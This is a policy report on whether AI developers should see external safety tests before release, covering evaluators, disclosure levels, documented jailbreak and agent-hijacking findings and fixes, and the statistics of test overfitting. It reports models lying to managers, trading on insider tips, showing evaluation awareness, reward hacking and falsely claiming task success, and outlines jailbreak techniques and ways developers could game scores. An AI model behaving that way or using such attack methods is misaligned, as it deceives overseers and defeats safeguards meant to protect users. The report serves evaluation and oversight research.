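# Should AI Developers Get Private Pre-Release Access to External Safety Tests?

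## What a developer can be shown before release

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for dangers before release, and they often let outside organisations test them too. These organisations check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether its protections against misuse have weaknesses, and whether the model itself behaves badly, for example by deceiving the people it works for. In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release, and the external evaluator is the outside organisation, public or private, that tests it.

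Suppose an evaluator finds a serious weakness in a model three weeks before launch. The developer can fix it faster if it sees exactly what went wrong. But a developer that has seen the test can also tune the model to pass it, and then everyone else learns much less from a good result. Someone therefore has to decide how much of an external safety test the developer may see while it can still change the model.

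### Who tests, and when

Some evaluators are government bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private, such as METR, which measures how much models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against human control. Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some run their own tests, some review the methods behind OpenAI's tests, and some are subject experts who try the model on tasks in their field and grade its help. Secrecy matters mainly for the outsiders' own tests, since OpenAI already owns the tests whose methods are reviewed.

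Evaluators may test a model more than once before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (snapshots from before the model was finished) and then the final launch candidates (versions OpenAI might release). Finding a problem in an early checkpoint leaves the developer time to fix it. Repeated testing also means that the developer may see several results before it settles on a model.

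Evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days where they used to get weeks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest. A week is hardly enough for the lightest round, let alone for a repair and a second test. Evaluators also can't easily insist on more time, because companies give this access voluntarily and, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "You have to stay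 on their good side."

### What a test consists of

A test is a collection of items, each with a scoring rule. An item can be a single exam question or a whole scenario, such as a simulated company network with a hidden file for the model to find. For open-ended answers, the scoring rule is usually a rubric. A guide from a group of government testing bodies describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). A person or another AI model applies the rule. The transcript records what the model received and did, and the score adds up the results.

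Evaluators run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retries that let it work through a long task. The harness, budget and scoring rule can all change the score a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance on a simulated cyberattack improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It also reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts. A developer that knows these settings therefore has valuable information about the test, even if it has never seen a test item.

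### Access to the model and access to the test

"Access" can mean the developer's access to the test or the evaluator's access to the model. Most of the published argument concerns the evaluator's access, which Charnock and colleagues divide into the depth of access, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness.

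The newest arrangements put evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Critics found the terms narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

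How much the developer can see of the test does not depend on how much the evaluator can see of the model. An evaluator could inspect every part of a model while the developer sees nothing of the test. When a released model is tested on a public benchmark, the developer can download every item, but the evaluator may have no more access to the model than an ordinary customer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to get deep access to company secrets and also want the audit criteria protected against gaming, and these two aims are compatible.

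Giving an evaluator access to a model can also give the developer access to the test, because the evaluator usually runs its items on the developer's computers, which could keep copies. AISI has named guarantees against logging as one way to protect its tests, and OpenAI offers to retain no data "where needed".

### Three kinds of safety test

**Dangerous capability.** These tests measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. An early test from the AI Safety Institute (2024) used 101 microbiology questions. Leading models' accuracy on them rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Evaluators may lower the safeguards first, as OpenAI (2026) explained about cyber tests, so the score measures the model's underlying skill and is weak evidence of how the released product behaves.

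A low score favours the developer, at least when release depends on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described what a high score can lead to. AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic was then withholding Mythos, a model of similar ability, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on its safeguards. Developers probably have some reason to want a high score too, since customers also pay for skill at finding software flaws.

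**Safeguard strength.** A safeguard is a model's tendency to refuse, a filter or a monitor meant to stop harmful use. The evaluator attacks it and measures the break rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. A lower rate is safer and favours the developer.

**The model's own conduct.** Here the evaluator tests what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In a demonstration that Apollo Research built for the AI Safety Institute, a model managing a fictional company's portfolio received an illegal insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. A low rate of bad behaviour again favours the developer, but it is harder to trust because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave accordingly. In a case OpenAI cites, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that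 high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison samples.

### An invented test of 400 attacks

In a hypothetical safeguard test, an evaluator has 400 attacks, each a scripted attempt to get a model's help with computer crime. The evaluator drew them at random from a far larger pool of attacks of the same kind. If it tried the whole pool, 10% would succeed. That 10% is the model's true break rate, which nobody knows in a real test.

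The test estimates the model's true break rate, the share of attacks that succeed. If that rate is 10%, on average 40 of the 400 attacks will succeed, but the count will vary with which attacks are randomly drawn. About 95 times in 100, it will fall between 28 and 52, giving a measured break rate of 7% to 13%.

### The levels of disclosure

The evaluator in this example can tell the developer almost nothing, almost everything, or something in between.

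| Level | What the developer receives | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | "We test for help with computer crime" | Strengthen the whole area, without being able to aim at the test |
| Method | The types of attack, the harness and the scoring rule | Write imitation attacks and rehearse; exploit quirks in the scoring |
| Sample items | Ten of the attacks, word for word | Imitate the test more closely; point out unfair scoring |
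| Total score | "40 of 400 succeeded" | Delay the release, or compare one candidate with another |
| Scores by category | "25 of the 40 used role-play" | Send its engineers to the weakest spot |
| Transcripts of failures | The full record of the 40 successful attacks | Work out why each one succeeded, or just teach the model to refuse those 40 |
| All the items | All 400 attacks with their scoring rules | Train on them, on purpose or by accident |
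| Unlimited runs | The whole working test, for use on any candidate | Check every change and keep whatever scores best |

The order is rough. A total score ranks above sample items, even though only the sample items reveal the test's wording, because the score is the first thing on the list that shows the developer how its own model did.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) started near the top of the table. In 2024 it published its list of topics but kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It later described its techniques in general terms, and in *Early lessons* it treated how much to share with companies as an open question. It wanted to give them enough to trust the results and fix problems "without revealing our full testing methodology".

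Transcripts need particular care because a transcript of a failure contains the test item. A developer that receives transcripts of its 40 failures, even if only to understand them, has seen a tenth of the test. The evaluator could instead describe the weakness ("the filter misses requests split across several messages"), which is less useful to an engineer but does not reveal the items.

Real tests also mix levels. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, according to its own report, and AISI's experts devised a way to get them past the safeguards. OpenAI therefore knew half of each test item, the request, from the start. This hardly matters here because AISI found a single attack pattern that worked across the requests. If the model had refused them all, readers would have had reason to ask whether it would also refuse requests that OpenAI had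 not written.

### Finding faults and measuring safety

A safety test can find faults for the developer to repair and measure how safe the model is. AISI says its work does both, by helping developers strengthen safeguards after specific attacks and by independently verifying companies' claims. Developers value the repairs, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by CAISI and AISI with concrete improvements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

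A developer needs detailed test results to fix the problems they reveal. But measuring a model's safety requires attacks the developer has not prepared for, because real attackers will not share theirs in advance. These needs conflict as soon as anyone reuses test items the developer has seen.

Suppose the evaluator in the 400-attack example gives the developer the transcripts of the 40 attacks that succeeded. A thorough developer finds and fixes the weakness behind most of them, which lowers its model's true break rate from 10% to 4%. A careless developer only trains its model to refuse those 40 texts, so the model's true break rate stays at about 10%. When the evaluator reruns the 400 attacks, both models stop all of them. Both developers can then report a break rate of zero, and the rerun doesn't distinguish the two models. On 400 new attacks from the same pool, the thorough developer's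 model would fail about 16 times and the careless developer's about 40 times.

The careless developer's result is an example of overfitting, in which a model improves on the items used to tune it but the improvement does not carry over to new items of the same kind. This can happen unintentionally, because an engineer may believe that a fix is general and have only the old attacks to test it on.

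The old items are also no longer useful for repair. The thorough developer's model still gives in to 4% of attacks, but the developer can't find the remaining weaknesses with any of the 400 old items and needs new ones.

Contamination, a related problem, occurs when test items, answers or close copies reach the model through its training data, or when the model finds them during the test, for instance by searching the web. Leaked attacks can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Leaked answers to a capability test, however, raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. To cheat on such a test, a developer that wanted its model to look safe would have to train it to fail the items.

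The usual remedy is to keep two sets of test items. The developer may see and use the practice set while improving the model. Only the evaluator sees the hidden set, which it uses to check whether the improvements hold on unseen cases. Evaluators already follow a similar rule when they adjust their own prompts and settings to get the best performance out of a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells them to tune on data separate from the data used for the final score, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in such tuning. The case for holding developers to the same rule is, if anything, stronger, because an evaluator can adjust only the set-up around the model, whereas a developer can change the model itself and has a stake in the score.

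## What early access helps developers fix

If an evaluator finds a weakness but hides the test and its details from the developer, the developer may release the model without fixing it. The strongest argument for early access is that outsiders have found serious faults and told developers exactly what was wrong, and the developers have fixed them.

The best-documented fixes date from 2025, when CAISI and AISI, the American and British government testers, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost all the detail comes from the companies, which naturally want to look cooperative, but the governments confirm the outline. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI deep access,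 including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for everything else.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites and computers for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI learn how the system was built, and CAISI later attacked the released version and found two security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used these to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

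CAISI at first thought these flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block them. Then the team combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

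This repair went about as well as a repair can, but it's a slightly awkward argument for access before release because the flaws were already in a live product. Early access helped indirectly, by giving CAISI a head start on understanding the architecture. Disclosure also did the evaluator almost no harm, since CAISI handed over one working attack and had no bank of similar test items to protect. Security researchers have reported software flaws to companies in much the same way for decades.

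### Months of attack and repair

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse was longer and messier. Starting in May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attack patterns that each get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. They continued this through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week.

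OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some of the guardrails removed, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitor models that screen conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, because AISI had found configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Others led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies, or to retrain parts of its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content. OpenAI does not say how long individual fixes took.

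In this case, AISI retested repeatedly, developing new attacks as the defences changed. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and it triggered so many moderation flags in the process that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that a repair also worked against attacks other than those that prompted it. OpenAI's account does not give the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the repairs, which would make the evidence stronger.

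OpenAI says it made its monitors more robust by "improving and measuring" them against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. It therefore used the same jailbreaks to improve the monitors and to test them. That is a sensible way to make repairs, but a good score on that set is only weak evidence of how the monitors would handle new attacks. AISI's later rounds of testing provide better evidence of that.

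Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both institutes. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes tested the classifiers before and after deployment. They found that certain false annotations could get content past the classifiers entirely, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also disguised harmful requests by encoding them or splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content.

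One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the standard detection methods. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of weakness, rather than patching only that exploit. If so, it behaved like the thorough developer in the 400-attack example after seeing a single attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it had not fully fixed this problem and was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

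Anthropic says much more about what it gave the institutes' testers than about what they gave back. It gave them architecture documents, lists of known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They communicated daily during critical phases. The testers evidently disclosed at least some attacks in full, because Anthropic had to know what a particular annotation was to patch it. Anthropic doesn't say how long fixes took. It kept giving the testers its latest systems as it improved them, which makes retesting likely, but it reports no retest result for any particular fix.

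### The GPT-5.5 repair that AISI could not check

In 2026 AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found one pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop, according to OpenAI's system card, the safety report it published with the model. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over many turns. OpenAI later explained in its playbook for evaluators that AISI's experts had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept reapplying the pattern even after the safeguards blocked a step.

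OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify whether the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided for the check had a configuration problem.

Other outsiders did test the final configuration. OpenAI ran separate campaigns in which external experts tried to get past the cyber safeguards, using requests and scoring rubrics chosen to probe the limits of its policy. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI's jailbreak was among them, and the experts had already found these attacks. In the 400-attack example, the careless developer also blocked every attack it had seen. The biological safeguard campaigns for GPT-5.5 also ended with a check on jailbreaks that the testers had already identified.

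More disclosure would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI already had the requests and apparently the attack too. AISI lacked a working copy of the final system and a little time to test it. The first break took six hours, so even one more day of fresh attacks would have given readers some evidence about the repair.

By July 2026 OpenAI had said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that when someone reports a jailbreak, it reproduces the jailbreak, mitigates it and retests for it. The retest sounds like a check on the reported attack, which is necessary but has the weakness just described. The company also promised continuous automated attacks on the deployed model, which could reveal new patterns.

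### How often companies respond

Developers may not fix what outsiders find as often as these cases suggest. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of such fixes across the field in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier (most advanced) models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

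The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate company response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They set a fairly high bar, since the company had to have publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%), leaving 25 that met the bar. Policymakers did little better. The team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case.

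The 86% of serious findings counted as having no company response include any faults that a company fixed quietly, or announced fixing without crediting the outsider, so the share that companies ignored may be lower. The sample also consists of published reports, so it may miss weaknesses that an evaluator reports privately and the developer repairs before launch, especially where the developer has negotiated time to fix findings before publication. The study therefore probably undercounts the kind of repair that early access is supposed to produce, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

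The headline counts also don't separate companies that received full transcripts from companies that read a public summary, so they can't show whether developers fix more faults when they get more detail. Even if the counts were split this way, a correlation could be misleading, because evaluators probably share more detail about the worst faults, which developers have the most reason to fix anyway.

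Still, 25 attributable responses to 179 serious findings is a poor public record, and it weakens any argument that assumes developers fix the problems they see. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies more consistent. An evaluator that hands over transcripts could reasonably ask the developer to describe the repair in writing in return.

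### Faults in the test itself

Developers' second argument for access is that the test may be wrong. OpenAI lists the usual defects: incorrect answer keys, ambiguous prompts, missing files, unreliable tools and scoring rules that require details not mentioned in the task. A developer that reads the transcripts might notice that its model solved a task but was marked as failing, or that the evaluator's set-up kept the model from doing its best.

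The argument is sound, but an evaluator that relies on developers to find its mistakes should expect to hear mainly about those that make models look less safe than they are. A broken task in a dangerous-capability test usually does the opposite, making the model look weaker and therefore safer. A developer eager to release has little reason to complain about that, and much more reason to complain about a safeguard test that counts harmless answers as successful attacks.

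Developers did not make the best-known corrections to outside safety tests. AISI itself found that a larger token budget improved performance in its simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. In its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks and 100 million on the simulated networks, and OpenAI reports that performance was still improving at those limits. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step corporate attack in one of ten attempts, and the best result on record was three of ten. Both figures might well have been higher with a larger budget. OpenAI rightly concludes that when performance is still rising at the end of the budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

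By contrast, METR corrected its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 downward, from about 13 hours to about 6. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts a model will complete with a given reliability. The estimate fell because human reviewers threw out successes that came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or the scorer. In its account of the episode, OpenAI describes the review as part of METR's own evaluation and does not claim any role in it.

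According to OpenAI, METR detected so much cheating by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that it did not consider its measurement of the model's time horizon robust. METR instead used other test results and OpenAI's incident reports to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Both evaluators could find this behaviour in their own records without showing the developer the test.

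Developers know things about their models that evaluators don't. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as it grows. An evaluator who left out compaction would underestimate the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex. To give such advice, a developer needs to know the evaluator's harness, tools and budget (the "method" level of disclosure), but not the tasks.

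Scoring errors in individual tasks are harder to find because someone has to read the tasks. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, it found many items that rejected correct solutions, and it could find them only because it could read the items. But the reader does not have to be the developer whose model is being tested. While preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI ran its own experiment to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training, and asked outside assessors to review the method. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed them records of the model's attempts and details of the training. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

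In that case the developer owned the test and outsiders found the gaps. This is good evidence that tests improve when people who didn't write them can inspect them. An evaluator could get much of the same benefit by asking a second evaluator to check its tasks and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. The second evaluator may know the model less well than the developer does, but it would have no stake in the model's launch.

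### How much detail the repairs needed

The companies' accounts do not list everything that was shared, so the last column below is inferred from the kind of fault and fix.

| Problem | Who found it | Least disclosure the repair needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | One working attack in full |
| Ways around moderation in OpenAI's products | AISI | A written description of each |
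| Universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards | AISI | Transcripts of successful attacks |
| False annotations that fooled Anthropic's classifiers | Government testers | A written description, which amounts to the attack itself |
| Disguised requests that Anthropic's classifiers missed | Government testers | A description of the method and some examples |
| The cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | AISI | The attack pattern, since OpenAI had written the requests |
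| Token budgets that understated cyber ability | AISI | None; advice from the developer would need the method |
| METR's inflated estimate for GPT-5.4 | Human reviewers in METR's evaluation | None |

A written finding and a few transcripts would have been enough in nearly every case. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a developer needed a complete set of test items or the ability to run the evaluator's test whenever it liked. The biological safeguards come closest to an exception, because OpenAI worked through more than a dozen reports and measured its monitors against a whole set of jailbreaks, but even there it needed only attacks that had succeeded.

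Developers can fairly reply that a written description alone may not convince anyone that a fault matters. CAISI's experts thought the ChatGPT Agent flaws were harmless until they built a working attack, and a busy engineer at OpenAI might have thought so too. A developer also has to reproduce a failure before it can tell whether a fix has worked. Safeguards have several layers and many settings, and an attack that succeeds against one configuration may fail against another. These are good reasons to include at least one complete transcript and the exact configuration with each finding.

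They can also argue that a few transcripts are too few. An engineer who sees three disguised requests may simply block those three disguises, while one who sees thirty has a better chance of finding what they have in common. On this view, disclosing too few examples causes overfitting. The argument has some merit, particularly when the repair means retraining a classifier, which needs many examples. But Anthropic redesigned its architecture after one jailbreak, so a clear explanation of why an attack works may be more useful than another twenty examples. Large developers can also generate as many variants of a disclosed attack as they want. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A small developer may not have the resources to generate its own variants, but an evaluator could write extra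 practice examples for it without using the hidden set.

The developers' best argument is probably that early access helps them fix flaws faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe frequent conversations between technical teams, and Anthropic says that sustained work helps testers understand the system well enough to find more complex flaws. An engineer who can ask "does it still work if we change this?" will get further in a week than one who has only a report. Evaluators can have these conversations about attacks they have already disclosed, but they need to keep track of what they say, since a helpful answer in a weekly call can reveal as much as a transcript.

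Some proposals go well beyond sharing a few transcripts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the assessed company receive the full report and record, including confidential information. The company could then check every score and dispute the unfair ones. But if the record included the test items, the evaluator would need a new set before it could test the next candidate on unseen cases. That would be a small problem if the test was a one-off, but a large one if the developer was due to return a repaired version in two weeks.

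Developers need less detail about a test to fix faults in a model's conduct than one might expect. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. To work on this, OpenAI needs to know that the model tends to claim success when a task can't be done, and perhaps to read a few examples. It can then write its own impossible tasks and keep Apollo's for checking the result.

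Disclosure often weakens a test more than the government cases suggest. CAISI and AISI sent experts to invent attacks, and those experts could still invent more after disclosing one. But an evaluator with a fixed set of 400 attacks loses part of its test with each transcript it hands over. The repairs of 2025 are a strong argument for telling developers about the attacks that succeeded, but they give an evaluator no reason to hand over the rest.

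## How repeated testing can improve a score without improving safety

A developer that tests repeatedly on the same items can raise its score without making its model any safer. It can pick whichever of several candidate models happened to score best, adjust the model after each score, patch the specific failures it has seen, or train on the items. Picking and adjusting require only total scores, patching requires transcripts, and training requires the items or something close to them. None of this requires bad faith, and an engineer working to a deadline will probably do at least one of these things by default.

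### Picking the best of several candidates

On the earlier hypothetical test of 400 attacks, the measured break rate of a model with a true rate of 10% would vary by chance. The standard error (the typical size of that variation) is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the developer has 20 candidates, all with a true break rate of 10%. It submits them all and releases the one with the lowest score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the lowest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 2.8 points, below the true rate. The released model therefore scores about 7.2%, but it is no safer than the other 19.

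Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the problem, though. All 20 candidates face the same 400 attacks, so if the evaluator happens to draw an easy set, they all look good. Picking the best candidate can't exploit this shared luck. If the errors correlate at 0.75, the scores differ only half as much, and the winner's score averages about 8.6%. Any two candidates would then get different results on about 18 of the 400 attacks, compared with 72 if the errors were independent.

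Any figure for the correlation between model versions' safety test results is a guess, but image classifiers offer a comparison. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 of them. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.6. Successive versions of one company's model are probably more alike than classifiers from different research groups, so 0.75 seems reasonable for safety tests.

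| Equally unsafe candidates | Average lowest score, independent errors | Average lowest score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 8.1% |

A difference of a point and a half can matter a great deal if there is a pass mark. Suppose the developer may release any model that scores 8% or less. A single candidate with a true rate of 10% passes about one time in ten. With 20 such candidates, at least one passes nearly nine times in ten if the errors are independent, and a little over a third of the time if they have a correlation of 0.75.

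In practice, candidates also differ in how safe they are, so picking the best scorer does some good. If their true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent, the best-scoring of 20 candidates will score about 6% and have a true rate of about 8%. The developer has chosen a safer model, but only half of the apparent improvement is real.

### Adjusting the model after each score

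A developer that waits for each score before making the next change can make the score more misleading with the same number of tests. Suppose it changes a filter, resubmits the model, and keeps the change only if the score falls. Suppose also that, across the whole pool of attacks, each change blocks a random tenth of those that currently work and lets through the same number that were previously blocked, so the true break rate stays at 10%.

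On the 400 test attacks, however, the gains and losses rarely cancel exactly, and the developer keeps only the changes that happened to lower the score. By a rough calculation, 20 such changes bring the score down to about 6.5%, and 50 bring it below 5%. Picking among 20 similar candidates brought it down only to 8.6%. Successive changes lower the score further because their chance gains add up, while a developer that picks one candidate gets only that candidate's chance gain.

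In this example, the developer never sees an attack. It may also believe that its filter is improving because the score is falling.

### Patching the exact failures

With transcripts, the developer can work much faster. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 attacks in the pool succeed, and the developer, like the careless one described earlier, blocks only the 40 texts that succeeded in the test.

| Failures patched | Score on the 400 seen attacks | Break rate on new attacks |
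|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% |
| 40 | 0% | 10% |

If the 400 attacks had been new to the developer, a score of zero would justify 95% confidence that the true break rate was below about 0.75%. A reader who doesn't know about the patching might draw that conclusion and be wrong by a factor of more than 13.

Real patches usually stop more than one attack. For the score of zero to be accurate, each of the 40 patches would have to stop, on average, another 249 attacks in the pool. If each stopped another 100, the true rate would fall to about 6%, a useful improvement, but the score on the old attacks would be zero in both cases.

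### Training on the items or close copies

A developer can add the test's attacks to its training data, each paired with a refusal. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse those attacks and, to some extent, similar ones. Developers can also train on test material by accident. One team may collect logs from old tests into a general safety dataset that another team trains on, or a developer may ask a model to write thousands of practice attacks in the style of ten samples.

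Close copies of test attacks are harder to catch than exact ones. Suppose the evaluator built its 400 attacks from 40 templates, each filled in with ten targets. A model trained on one attack from each template may also refuse the other 360. If the evaluator then retests with new targets in the old templates, the result will look reassuring, but an attacker who uses a different template may still succeed.

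### How fast the error can grow

The statistical work on this problem is about ten years old and comes mostly from machine-learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions to be scored on the same holdout (data kept out of training). If k models are chosen before anyone sees a score, the largest error in their scores on a holdout of n items grows roughly as √(log k / n). Mania and colleagues explain that if each model may depend on earlier scores, a simple strategy can push the error up to about √(k/n).

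These formulas describe how the error grows, not its exact size. Suppose a developer goes from testing 20 candidates to testing 400. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the error grows by about 41%, because log 400 is twice log 20, and the evaluator can cancel that growth by doubling the test from 400 attacks to 800. If the developer adapts to each score, the worst-case error grows to about 4.5 times its original size, and the evaluator needs 8,000 attacks to cancel that growth.

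*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant can raise a score without knowing anything about the subject. In a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers, the contestant submits many lists of random guesses. About half score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and builds a final list from their majority vote on each answer. The small advantages add up, so the final list beats 50% on the scored answers, though it does no better than chance on any others. Its advantage grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of lists submitted and n is the number of scored answers.

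An analyst can also inflate a score this way without meaning to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of this. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the same holdout. It scored over 63%, more than 13 points too high, even though the holdout was 25 times the size of the 400-attack test.

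### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both groups designed ways of answering repeated questions that give away less about the holdout. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, which they call Thresholdout, would work like this in a safety test:

1. The evaluator keeps a hidden set and chooses a tolerance, an amount of random noise and a budget.
2. The developer measures a candidate's break rate on the practice set and submits the candidate.
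3. The evaluator measures the break rate on the hidden set and compares the two rates in private.
4. If the gap is within the tolerance, which the noise blurs a little, the evaluator returns the practice rate. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, the evaluator returns the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

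The developer uses up its budget only when its practice score is misleading, so a developer that makes general repairs can keep testing for a long time. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their noise experiment with this method and a tolerance of 4 points, the false score of 63% no longer appeared.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a test as small as a safety test. Applied as written, the theorem would require more than four million attacks to keep 20 answers within 5 points of the truth at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment. An evaluator with 400 attacks could still use the procedure but shouldn't claim the guarantee.

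The Ladder needs no practice set and is simpler:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, the smallest improvement it will report.
2. It measures each new candidate's break rate in private.
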